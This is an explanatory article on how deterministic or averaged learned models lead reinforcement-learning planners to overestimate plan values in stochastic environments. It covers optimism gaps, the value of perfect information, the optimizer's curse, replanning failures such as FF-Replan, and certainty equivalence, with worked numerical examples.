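# Deterministic learned models in stochastic environments and overoptimistic planning

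## Planning with a learned model when outcomes are random

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model from recorded experience that predicts the results of its actions, then uses the predictions to choose among actions. Many learned models are deterministic, meaning they give exactly one prediction for each situation and action. When the same action can have several outcomes, a deterministic model predicts only one of them, or a blend of them, and the agent plans as if that prediction were certain.

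*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a small driving task in which one car follows another along a straight road. Half of the time the car ahead brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it immediately accelerates to its maximum speed. The following car can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the two cases. If it plans with a model that predicts only that the car ahead drives on, the best plan under that model is to stay fast and close, and the predicted value leaves out the crash that happens when the car ahead brakes. The optimism gap is the difference between the value a planner predicts for its plan and the average return the plan earns in the real environment.

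### States, rewards and plans

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of both cars. An action is something the agent can do, here accelerate or brake. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that in this task grows with the distance covered and drops by 100 for a crash. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent actually collects in one episode (one run from start to finish), so it depends partly on luck. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

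A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state is the average return from that state under a given policy, and the value of an action is the average return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. Return and value are easy to confuse, and doing so causes much of the trouble with overoptimistic planners. For example, a driver who tailgates gets a high return if the car ahead happens to accelerate, but tailgating still has a low value because its average return is low.

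The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state already contains everything in the past that bears on the next one. In a deterministic environment p puts all its weight on a single next state; in a stochastic environment it spreads the weight over several. The value of acting as well as possible then satisfies Bellman's equation:

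V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation contains a maximum and an average. The maximum is there because the agent picks the action, and the average is there because the agent does not pick what happens next. Overoptimistic planning begins when something else takes the place of that average.

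A learned model typically takes in a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues, 2021) defines planning as the process that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. Some agents plan in the background. In the Dyna architecture, for example, the agent updates its value estimates from transitions made up by the model, as if they had really occurred. Other agents plan when they need to choose an action. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) reduces this approach to two steps: fitting a predictor to data, then predicting the outcomes of many candidate action sequences and selecting the best.

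The second step produces an open-loop plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, whereas a closed-loop plan reacts to what happens ("follow closely, but brake if the car ahead brakes"). Under a deterministic model, the best plan of either kind gets the same score, because the model predicts only one outcome at each step and there is nothing to react to. In the driving task itself, the best closed-loop plan scores much higher than the best open-loop plan.

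### What a single prediction leaves out

A complete prediction would be the whole distribution p(s′ | s, a). Model builders seldom attempt this in full generality because of the distribution's size, as Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Planning with Expectation Models*. If m numbers describe a state, the average next state also takes m numbers, but the second moment of the distribution takes m × m and the third takes m × m × m. With a hundred features, the third moment alone has a million entries. Most models therefore return something smaller than the full distribution, and a planner's errors depend on what the model returns.

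An expectation model returns the average of the possible next states. Suppose the car ahead is equally likely to be standing still or travelling at 10 metres per second in the next state. The model predicts 5 metres per second, a speed the car has in neither case. Averages also lose the connections between features. Wan and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no features that each occur with probability 0.5 but never together. The model outputs 0.5 for both, as it would if they always occurred together. A third feature for "both at once" would capture the difference, if the builder knows to add it.

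Planning with the expectation model gives the same answer as planning with the full distribution when the value function is linear in the features. Value is then a weighted sum w · x, so the average of w · x′ over the outcomes equals w · (the average x′). The features themselves may be complicated learned functions of the state, so this condition is less restrictive than it sounds. Kudashkina and colleagues narrowed the result when they turned from evaluating a fixed policy to finding a good one. In that setting the planner must update the values of states rather than actions, because the update for an action's value contains a maximum over the next action, which is not linear.

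Averaging over outcomes can also make a model too pessimistic. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a test in which an expectation model predicted a value of 1/3 for the indicator that marks a prize, a value that never occurs in the environment. The agent's value table treated anything below 0.5 as "off", so the agent never saw a prize in the model's predictions. An agent that planned five steps ahead with this model never learned to collect the prize. Cutting the horizon to two steps helped slightly, but the agent still failed to learn.

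A sample model draws one possible outcome each time the planner queries it. Every draw is a situation that could really arise, which is an advantage over the average, but one draw doesn't show the other outcomes or their probabilities. The planner needs many draws to estimate these, and the number of branches multiplies with each further step. Using only a few draws is risky when the planner then picks the best-looking result. If it checks five nearly identical plans for following closely, each against one independent draw, the chance that at least one of them meets an accelerating car is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent, and that plan will look best.

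A model that returns only the most likely outcome leaves out all the others, however bad they are. If the car ahead brakes one time in ten, the model predicts that it will drive on, and the planner doesn't account for a crash. The prediction is the same whether the most likely outcome has a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. The label "most likely" can also be inaccurate. Villaflor and colleagues describe part of their system as predicting the most likely next state, but its output is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. Fitting such a curve to data with two clusters places the centre at their average, between them. Their system avoids this because an additional variable selects which of several futures to predict. Without that variable, the same training objective would produce an expectation model.

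The remaining kind of prediction is a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises a situation. The model is trained only so that the right rewards and values can be computed from this vector, which doesn't have to describe the next situation. It can encode that an action is worth 40 on average without representing the car or whether it brakes. *λ-models* (2023) presents this as an advantage specific to models trained on value, since algorithms such as Dreamer and MBPO try to model the full distribution of next states and therefore need a stochastic model. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that a deterministic latent model can be enough to get the values right over a single step, even in a stochastic environment. In their experiments, stochastic models still did better in some environments.

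The limit to a single step matters because, one second into the real drive, the agent sees whether the car ahead is braking and can choose accordingly. A single latent state does not branch into these two cases, so a planner that looks two or more steps ahead cannot work out a different response for each.

### Three designs that meet the problem differently

MuZero is the best-known agent that plans with a latent model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three neural networks:

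- The representation network h turns past observations, such as screen images, into a first latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics network g takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction network f reads from any latent state a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The agent can follow a hypothetical line of play without acting in the game by applying g repeatedly. Monte Carlo tree search organises these lines into a tree. Each simulation extends the tree, using the predicted policy to guide which actions to try and the predicted rewards and values to score the result. After the last simulation, the agent favours the action that the search visited most often. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

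During training, the networks predict five steps of a recorded game, given the actions taken. At each step, training compares their outputs with the observed reward, the policy recommended by the search, and a value target based on what happened later in the game. Nothing requires the latent state to resemble the true state of the game. The dynamics network is deterministic, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left stochastic transitions to future work.

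MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. These results are weak evidence of how well MuZero handles random outcomes, since a move in chess or Go has one fixed effect on the board. Almost all of the field's commonly used test environments were also deterministic as of 2023, according to *λ-models*.

Return-conditioned policies don't use an explicit model of the environment. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a Transformer (the network architecture behind large language models) trained on a fixed record of episodes. It takes past states and actions and a target return as input, and outputs the action most likely to lead to that return. To get good behaviour, the user sets a high target. In the driving record, close following is associated with the highest returns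 because the car ahead sometimes accelerated. A high target therefore leads the agent to copy the lucky drivers and follow closely, even though it can't control whether the car ahead accelerates.

Trajectory generators produce states, actions and rewards together as one imagined future, so sampling from the model and planning become nearly the same operation. The Trajectory Transformer generates this future piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence, and plans with beam search, which extends several partial sequences at once and keeps the most promising. Diffuser, the diffusion planner in Janner's thesis, starts from noise and refines the entire sequence of states and actions over many rounds, and a guide function can steer the result towards high reward.

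A good trajectory generator can produce some trajectories in which the car ahead brakes and others in which it accelerates, so its predictions need not be deterministic. The error comes from the search, which keeps the highest-scoring trajectory and so chooses the other car's behaviour along with the agent's own actions. This takes a maximum over outcomes the agent doesn't control, where Bellman's equation takes an average.

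### Chance, ignorance and hidden information

A model can also be wrong because it has seen too little data. More data reduces this error, but it doesn't reduce the randomness in the world. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior over the probability that the car ahead brakes, and updates it by Bayes' rule as Murphy describes for repeated yes-or-no outcomes. If the car brakes in five of the first ten runs, the agent's estimate of the probability is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If it brakes in five hundred of a thousand runs, the estimate is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.016. The agent then knows the braking probability almost exactly but can't predict the next run any better than before.

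Avoiding actions with little data therefore does not stop a planner from being too optimistic about random outcomes. Villaflor and colleagues make this distinction when describing the scope of their own work. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset are usually pessimistic about actions that the data hardly covers, because the model may fail to generalise to them. But the data may contain many examples of following another car closely, both with and without a crash, and a planner that scores this action by the runs without a crash will still overrate it.

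Much of what a planner has to treat as chance comes from seeing only part of the environment's state, not from randomness in the environment itself. Murphy writes the next state as a fixed function of the present state, the agent's action and a noise term, and notes that the agent usually sees only part of the state, often through imperfect sensors. This setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process. For example, a robot that sees a door may be in any of several corridors with similar doors. If it sometimes finds a kitchen behind the door and sometimes an office, the results of opening the door will look random in its records, even though each door leads to only one room.

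Compressing history into a state has the same effect. Kudashkina and colleagues stress that an agent's state is a summary of its history. Two different situations may share one summary. In the missing prize example, the next state followed a fixed rule, but a model that used only the current state could not recover the rule and predicted 1/3 instead.

Other agents add a lot of hidden state, because their intentions affect what happens next and no sensor measures them. The driver ahead may have decided long ago to brake, but from the car behind, braking and not braking still look equally likely. Better information can remove some of this uncertainty. A longer memory or a view of the traffic further ahead might reveal the braking in advance, but more recordings of only the two cars' positions and speeds would not. Until the agent has that information, its planner has to average over what the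 other driver may do or prepare for the worst case, and both require a model that represents the possible outcomes separately.

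## Calculating how far a deterministic plan overstates its value

For a single decision, the size of the error depends on the action a, the random outcome w, and the reward R(a, w) that the two produce together. The outcome w stands for everything the agent neither controls nor knows when it acts. If E denotes the average over all values of w, weighted by their probabilities, then

maxₐ E[R(a, w)] ≤ E[maxₐ R(a, w)] ≤ max over a and w of R(a, w)

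On the left, the agent picks the action with the best average over possible outcomes, as in Bellman's equation. This is the highest average return any agent can get if it must act before it learns w. The middle term is the average return when the agent learns w first and then picks the best action for it. On the right, the planner picks the outcome as well as the action.

For any outcome w, the best available reward is at least R(a, w) for every action a. Averaging over w preserves this order, so E[maxₐ R(a, w)] is at least maxₐ E[R(a, w)], the average reward of the best single action. The two are equal when one action is best under every outcome. E[maxₐ R(a, w)] also can't exceed the largest reward possible under any outcome, because the average of a set of numbers can't exceed the largest of them. These two values are equal when every outcome allows the same best reward.

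The derivation assumes that the agent's choice doesn't change the probabilities of w. The choice can still affect the outcome. For example, if w describes how slippery the road is, R determines whether the car skids at the chosen speed. Recorded data can violate the assumption if the behaviour policy's actions were correlated with w. This confounding is a separate source of error.

### Betting on a coin and the value of perfect information

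Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin flip or decline the bet. The reward is 10 for a right guess, −10 for a wrong guess, and 1 for declining.

| Action | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Guess tails | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best action for each result | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best true value is 1, which the agent gets by declining. An agent that knew the result in advance would always guess correctly and collect 10. The difference of 9 is the expected value of perfect information. Birge and Louveaux (2011), in *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*, trace this concept to decision analysis and define it as the most a decision maker would pay for complete and accurate information about the future. They call the middle term of the inequality the wait-and-see value. Their signs are reversed because they minimise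 costs. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) maximises a payoff, so its version matches the inequality above.

A planner that samples one flip and treats it as certain predicts the wait-and-see value, because guessing the sampled side appears to earn 10. The real coin lands independently of the sample, so the agent earns 0 on average and its optimism gap is 10. Of this gap, 9 is the difference between the prediction and the best achievable value. The remaining 1 is the actual loss, since the agent could have earned 1 by declining.

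Sampling more flips doesn't correct the overestimate if the planner solves each one separately. A thousand samples lead to a thousand plans that each predict 10, so their average is also 10. Yoon, Fern and colleagues built a planner around this calculation in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (2008). It outperformed several probabilistic planners on many problems, but they also gave examples in which the approach goes wrong.

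Such planners can reduce the error by keeping the first action the same across all samples and letting only the later actions differ. This solves the original coin bet, because each guess then gets its true average of 0. It fails if the agent must first choose whether to enter the bet and, if it enters, must guess one step later. The planner can then pick the right guess for each sampled flip, so entering appears to be worth 10, compared with 1 for declining. The agent enters and earns 0 on average.

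The wait-and-see value is still useful as an upper bound. *DESPOT* (2016), which describes a planner for partially observable problems, uses it to bound what any policy could earn under the sampled scenarios. For hidden states, it also gives a version that solves the problem as if the agent could see the full state, then averages the resulting values over the states the agent might be in. A robot that can't tell which of two corridors it is in then gets a value that assumes it will soon know. The inequality therefore also covers facts that are already settled but unknown to the agent. Errors arise when a planner uses such an upper bound as an estimate of what its plan will earn.

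### Planning on the average outcome

An expectation model can mislead a planner even when perfect information is worth nothing. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be in the left or the right lane of a three-lane road. A crash gives a reward of −100 and a clear run gives 0. With the lanes numbered −1, 0 and 1 from left to right, the obstacle's average position is 0, so the model places it in the middle lane. The planner picks a side lane and predicts a reward of 0. But the car crashes half the time, so the average reward is −50, while the middle lane would always have been safe.

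All three terms of the inequality are 0 here, because staying in the middle is best no matter where the obstacle is. The planner's error comes from a different quantity, R(a, E[w]), the reward under an averaged outcome that never occurs. Birge and Louveaux measure the resulting loss with the value of the stochastic solution, which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward from the plan made for the average outcome. It is 50 on the three-lane road. In the coin bet it is 0 if the model averages the rewards of each guess, since the planner then correctly declines the bet.

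Neither measure can substitute for the other. Birge and Louveaux construct one problem in which perfect information is worth nothing and the value of the stochastic solution is 2.75, and another in which perfect information is worth 3 and the value of the stochastic solution is 0. *Securing the Flow* (2026) reports a similar difference in a model of energy shipping, where planners choose routes and stocks before they know which sea passages will be disrupted. A plan made for the average scenario cost 1.35 per cent more than a plan made for all nine scenarios, while perfect information would have saved only another 0.03 per cent.

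The optimism gap can also be much larger than the loss from a bad decision. The course notes *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* work through Birge and Louveaux's example of a farmer who must divide land among crops before knowing the weather. Yields are equally likely to be average, 20 per cent lower or 20 per cent higher.

| Quantity | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Profit predicted by the plan for average yields | 118,600 |
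| Average profit with a perfect forecast each year | 115,406 |
| Average profit of the best plan without a forecast | 108,390 |
| Average profit that the plan for average yields earns | 107,240 |

The optimism gap is $11,360, but planning with all three scenarios would raise the average profit by only $1,150. A perfect forecast would add another $7,016. Birge and Louveaux prove that, in a class of linear problems, neither of these amounts can exceed the optimism gap of the average-based plan. In this class, chance may change the constraints and the effects of the first decision, but not the prices or the effects of later decisions. The optimism gap is easy to compute, and a small one is enough to show that a stochastic model would add little in such a problem, though a large one doesn't mean that it would add much.

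The loss is also hard to judge from the amount of randomness alone. Birge and Louveaux consider an order that costs 6 per unit, plus 10 for each unit by which it misses a random target that averages half a unit. With a variance of 1/36, perfect information is worth 0.67 and the value of the stochastic solution is 1. In one of their variants, the variance rises to 1/16 and perfect information is worth 2, but the value of the stochastic solution falls to 0.

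### When averaging makes a planner too pessimistic

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the averaging error. If a function f is concave (curves downwards), then f(E[w]) ≥ E[f(w)], so a prediction based on the average outcome is either too high or exactly right. If f is convex (curves upwards), the inequality reverses and the prediction is either too low or exactly right. If f is linear, the two sides are equal, which is why expectation models introduce no averaging error when the value function is linear.

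On the three-lane road, the model overestimates the value of some lanes and underestimates another. For a car in the left lane, the reward is −100, 0 or 0 as the obstacle's position moves from left to right. These values are concave, so using the average position gives a prediction of 0 when the true value is −50. For a car in the middle lane, the rewards are 0, −100 and 0, which are convex, and the model predicts −100 when the true value is 0. Averaging the obstacle's position therefore overestimates each side lane by 50 and underestimates the middle lane by 100. The planner chooses a side lane because it picks the highest predicted value.

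If the value f is a smooth function of the outcome w, the overestimate is roughly −½ f″(E[w]) × Var(w), where f″ measures curvature and Var(w) is the variance of w. Suppose a robot's reward is minus the square of its distance from a target line, and a gust pushes it 3 units to the left or right of the line with equal chance. Its average position is on the line, so the model predicts a reward of 0, but the true average reward is −9. The formula gives exactly this overestimate of 9, since the curvature is −2 and the variance is 9.

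A deterministic model is often pessimistic when the agent will be able to react to the outcome. Suppose an agent will receive an offer worth +10 or −10 with equal chance, and can inspect it before accepting or refusing. It accepts the good offer and refuses the bad one, so the opportunity is worth 5 on average. An expectation model predicts an offer worth 0, so inspecting it appears to gain nothing. If inspecting the offer reduces the agent's reward by 2, an agent that plans with this model won't inspect it, although doing so would earn it 3 on average.

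This happens because the value of a future choice is a maximum over actions. When each action's reward is a linear function of the outcome, the maximum of these rewards is convex, so averaging the outcome before taking the maximum undervalues the choice. The wait-and-see calculation gives the correct value of 5 here because the agent sees the outcome before it chooses. It was wrong for the coin bet, where the agent had to guess before the flip.

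### Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

A planner can also overestimate its plan's value when it takes averages in the right order but uses too few samples. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article on decision analysis. Suppose a planner makes an unbiased estimate of each action's value, so that the errors average out to zero. The action with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have a favourable error, so its estimate is too high on average.

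Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let Vᵢ be the estimate for action i and μᵢ its true value. Let i* be the action with the highest estimate and j the action with the highest true value. Then

Vᵢ* − μᵢ* ≥ Vᵢ* − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The first step holds because μⱼ is the highest true value, and the second because Vᵢ* is the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen action's value, averages at least zero.

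If a planner chooses among ten actions that all have a true value of 0, and it estimates each one from a single independent sample from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its highest estimate averages about 1.54. The average is 0.56 with two actions and 0.85 with three. It rises more slowly as the number of actions grows, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about twice the standard deviation for 30 options.

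If the planner averages 16 samples for each of the ten actions, the standard deviation of each estimate falls to 1/√16, or 0.25. The highest estimate then averages about 0.38. Reducing that average to 0.1 would take roughly 240 samples per action, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

These examples use actions of equal value, for which the overestimate is largest. It shrinks when one action is clearly better, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the results for three options after they found an error in their simulation. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimates, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as originally printed. At a difference of two standard deviations, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05. The uncorrected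 numbers still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

More samples cure the optimizer's curse but don't close the perfect-information gap. The reason is the order in which the planner averages and maximises. With n sampled outcomes w₁ to wₙ, it can calculate either of two quantities:

- Average first: maxₐ (1/n) Σ R(a, wᵢ)
- Maximise first: (1/n) Σ maxₐ R(a, wᵢ)

With one sample, the two planners are identical and both predict 10 in the coin bet. With two samples, the planner that averages first draws matching flips half of the time and predicts 10. Otherwise the flips cancel and it declines the bet for a value of 1, so its prediction averages 5.5. With a hundred samples its average prediction is about 1.2, and with more it approaches the true best value of 1. The planner that maximises first predicts 10 however many samples it draws, because it estimates the wait-and-see value, which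 is 10.

The overestimate also depends on whether the planner tests all actions on the same samples. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options, each equally likely to get a high or a low estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75 per cent of the time, so the chosen option looks too good on average. If the errors always move together, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, and the bias disappears. A planner that compares driving routes can therefore reduce this bias by testing them all against the same sampled weather, if rain slows every route by a similar amount.

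In the coin bet, sharing a sample makes the bias worse, because a flip that makes one guess right makes the other wrong. With one shared flip, one guess always looks right, so the planner always predicts 10. With a separate flip for each guess, at least one guess looks right 75 per cent of the time, and the prediction averages 7.75.

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule, which pulls each estimate towards a value the decision maker considered plausible beforehand. In the simplest normal case, where the prior average is 0, the planner multiplies each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²). Here τ² is the variance of true values among actions and σ² is the variance of the estimation error. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these distributions. The correction also depends on recognising the error as noise. When a planner maximises first in the coin bet, every sample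 returns exactly 10, so the spread of the results does not reveal the error.

### How the error grows with the horizon

The overestimate can grow with the length of the plan. Suppose each step gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The true value over T steps is 0, but a planner that can choose the outcomes picks +1 every time and predicts a return of T. The probability of that path is 2⁻ᵀ, which is 1 in 1,024 for 10 steps and about one in a million for 20. Over 100 steps, the planner predicts a return of 100, while the actual return has a standard deviation of 10 and so usually falls between −20 and 20.

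Replanning doesn't remove this error. After one real step the planner predicts a return of T − 1 for the remaining steps, then T − 2, and so on, even if the agent has been losing throughout. A discount factor limits the predicted return but may leave it large. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, however long the plan.

The actions make no difference in this task, so perfect information adds no value and the whole error lies between the middle and right terms of the inequality. Suppose instead that the agent guesses a coin flip at each step, receiving +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The true value is still 0, but an agent that knew all the flips in advance would collect T, so the whole error is now in the perfect-information gap.

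This difference affects which checks can detect the problem. In the guessing task, a planner can sample an ordinary sequence of flips, choose guesses that match it and predict a return of T. Removing improbable sequences wouldn't help, because all sequences are equally likely. The improbable event is the real flips matching the guesses, which again has probability 2⁻ᵀ.

Planners that sample a limited number of futures and keep the best one overestimate by less. In the task where actions make no difference, the best of ten sampled 100-step returns averages about 15, which is 1.54 times the returns' standard deviation of 10. With 30 samples, it averages about 20. More samples increase the error here because the planner treats each return as a separate candidate instead of averaging them. Return-conditioned policies can learn a similar bias from lucky episodes, without any search.

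Some planners weight each future by its probability, which reduces the inflated score but may not change the plan. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of treating planning as probabilistic inference. One of them, maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, searches for the single combination of states and actions with the highest value of λ × reward + log probability, where λ sets the weight of the reward. In the ±1 task, every path has the same probability, so the path with +1 at every step still has the highest score. With λ = 1, that score falls from T to about 0.31T, still well above the true average of 0.

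Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared planning methods on 5,000 small random problems whose exact solutions they could compute. MAP inference estimated values well and chose good actions when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. When the dynamics were highly random, a method that approximated the correct combination of averages and maxima did better.

Ignoring the agent's ability to react has the opposite effect and can understate the value. If a planner averages correctly over outcomes but considers only open-loop plans, the value it finds is at most that of the best closed-loop plan, which is at most the wait-and-see value. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task in which the agent could reduce its need to react later by accepting a penalty. A planner that accounted for future reactions avoided the penalty and earned 1, while one that scored only fixed action sequences accepted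 it and earned 0.33, even though it replanned after every step and could have reacted.

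## Judging whether the randomness matters for the task

A large optimism gap doesn't always lead to a bad decision, as the farmer's plan for average yields showed. A stochastic model is harder to train and slower to search, so a builder should first find out whether the randomness in a task changes what the agent ought to do. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does the outcome change which action is best? If one action beats all the others under every possible outcome, a planner that expects any one of those outcomes will choose it. An expectation model can still mislead the planner, because the average it predicts may not be a possible outcome.
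2. Does the agent see the outcome before its next decision? If it does, it can plan again from the real situation. Otherwise it goes on acting on a wrong prediction.
3. Can the agent undo a bad outcome, and what does that cost? Planning again helps only if good options remain.
4. Is the payoff roughly linear in the outcome? If it is, the payoff for the average outcome equals the average payoff.

If the outcome never changes the best action, a model that predicts one possible outcome is enough. If the agent sees each outcome in time and can recover with little loss, a deterministic model with frequent replanning usually works. If the payoff is linear, an expectation model, which predicts the average outcome, works. In the remaining cases, the planner needs the separate outcomes and their probabilities.

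### What happened when planners ignored the odds

The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, held in 2004, tested whether randomness matters without interference from errors in a learned model. Each planner received the full rules of every task, including the probability of each outcome. FF-Replan won even though it discarded the probabilities, which most entrants used.

In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) explain that the winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. It passed the resulting deterministic problem to a fast planner called FF and followed the plan until something unexpected happened, then replanned from the new state using the same deterministic rules.

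A later version kept every outcome but turned each one into a separate action. If a robot's grip could succeed or fail, the planner could choose between "grip and succeed" and "grip and fail". This lets the planner choose outcomes that are really random, as in the largest of the three values in the inequality for a single decision. Still, this version reached the goal in all 30 trials of each of the 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes. If a block lands on the table or a box goes to the wrong city in these tasks, the agent can try again.

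Assuming the most likely outcome can also be too pessimistic. In one travel problem, each action needed a completing step that rarely succeeded, so the agent had to repeat it until it worked. The winning version predicted that this step would always fail, so it found no plan that reached the goal and failed all 30 trials. The version that could choose its outcomes assumed the step would succeed, kept trying it and reached the goal every time.

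The competition also included two nearly identical driving problems. In both, a car can get a flat tyre on the way to its destination, and only one of two routes has spare tyres. In one problem the driver can call for roadside help at a penalty, while in the other a flat tyre without a spare ends the trip.

| | Help available | No help |
|---|---|---|
| Does a flat tyre change which route is best? | Yes | Yes |
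| Does the driver see it before the next decision? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the driver recover? | Yes, at a price | Only with a spare |
| Is the payoff roughly linear in the number of flat tyres? | Roughly, if each adds a similar cost | No, one can end the trip |
| Trials in which FF-Replan reached the goal | 30 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Both versions of FF-Replan got these results. Another entrant reached the goal in all 30 trials without help, so a much safer plan was available. The counts don't include the penalties for roadside help, so FF-Replan's perfect score in the easier problem doesn't mean it chose the route with the lowest penalties.

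### Why replanning can't take back a bet

Replanning corrects the planner's starting state but not the rules it uses to predict what comes next. After a flat tyre, FF-Replan searches for the best plan from the new state, but it still assumes that no other tyre will go flat.

Suppose a shortcut saves 10 minutes but carries a 10 per cent chance of a flat tyre. If a repair takes 60 minutes, flat tyres add an average of 6 minutes per trip, and the shortcut is still the better route. If a repair takes 200 minutes, they add an average of 20 minutes, so the shortcut makes the trip 10 minutes longer. A planner that ignores flat tyres takes the shortcut in both cases. The harm is limited as long as a repair is possible. If no repair is possible, one trip in ten fails, and a trip with 20 such shortcuts succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time. The planner still takes every shortcut, because after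 each success it again predicts no flat tyre on the next one.

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) called the problems that cause this kind of failure "probabilistically interesting". According to a blog post about their work, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem has more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices affect which path it takes. It also has a dead end, a state from which the agent can never reach the goal. At some point, the agent must choose between two actions that both might lead to the goal, one of which is more likely to lead to the dead end. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help if every action carries the same risk, and even a deterministic planner has no reason to choose a dangerous action that can't lead to the goal.

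Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder falls. People nearby will put the ladder back if the person calls for help. Climbing down without it has a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome predicts a safe climb and chooses it because it is the shorter plan. A planner that can choose its outcomes does the same. A third method gives each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The penalty for a safe climb is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, while the penalty for calling for help is zero because help is certain to come, so this planner chooses to call for help.

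The third method fails on other problems because it scores one sequence of events at a time. For example, suppose one route can reach the goal through ten sequences, each with a probability of 9 per cent, and another route can reach it through a single sequence with a probability of 50 per cent. The first route succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the planner picks the second.

These conditions concern only whether the agent reaches its goal. If time or money also matters, replanning can do badly even when there are no dead ends. On the block-stacking problems of the 2006 competition, FF-Replan needed about 73 actions per successful trial, while a planner called FOALP solved every problem with about 37.

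Hindsight optimisation is less optimistic than FF-Replan because it samples outcomes at random instead of letting the planner choose them. It draws a sequence of random numbers that fixes the result of every possible action at every future step, solves the resulting deterministic problem, and repeats this for many sequences. Each solution still uses future outcomes that would not be available in advance, so the predictions contain the perfect-information gap.

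How the planner combines the solutions also matters. Yoon and colleagues suggested in 2007 that the agent take the first action that appears most often among them. On the roof, this rule would still be dangerous if the planner favours shorter plans. Climbing is the shorter plan in the 60 per cent of sampled futures where it succeeds, so the agent would climb. Averaging the results of each first action correctly favours calling for help, which succeeds in every future.

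Yoon and colleagues also tested a simpler fix called policy rollout. The planner simulates each available action with the true probabilities, lets FF-Replan choose all later actions, and averages the results over many runs. For the first decision, it therefore averages over outcomes before picking the best action, and it doesn't assume that the agent knows the future. A prototype did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on a block-stacking task in which a block can explode and destroy what lies beneath it.

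### Linear dynamics with quadratic costs

In some tasks, an agent that plans with an expectation model overestimates the value of its plan but still chooses the best action. The best-known case is certainty equivalence, from control theory, in which the agent treats each uncertain quantity as equal to its average.

Suppose a robot is at distance x from a target line and moves by u. A gust then moves it by g, so its next position is x + u + g. The gust averages zero and has variance σ², whatever the robot does. The robot pays ru² for moving and q times its squared distance from the line afterwards. Its average cost is

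ru² + q(x + u)² + qσ²

The gust adds only qσ² to the expected cost, and this is the same for every u, so the best move is u = −qx/(q + r) with or without gusts. An expectation model leaves out qσ² and so predicts too low a cost, but planning with it still gives the best move.

The argument extends to longer plans. With the best move, the average cost is qr/(q + r) × x² + qσ², which is again a multiple of the squared distance plus a constant. The planner can add this to the cost of the step before and repeat the calculation, and the gusts still contribute only a constant. The robot must observe its position after each gust and base its next move on that position, because a fixed sequence of moves would not correct for the gusts.

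This result fails if the agent's action affects the amount of noise. If faster movement makes the robot less precise, so that σ² = ku², the best move shrinks to −qx/(q + r + qk). A planner with an expectation model leaves out this added noise and moves too far.

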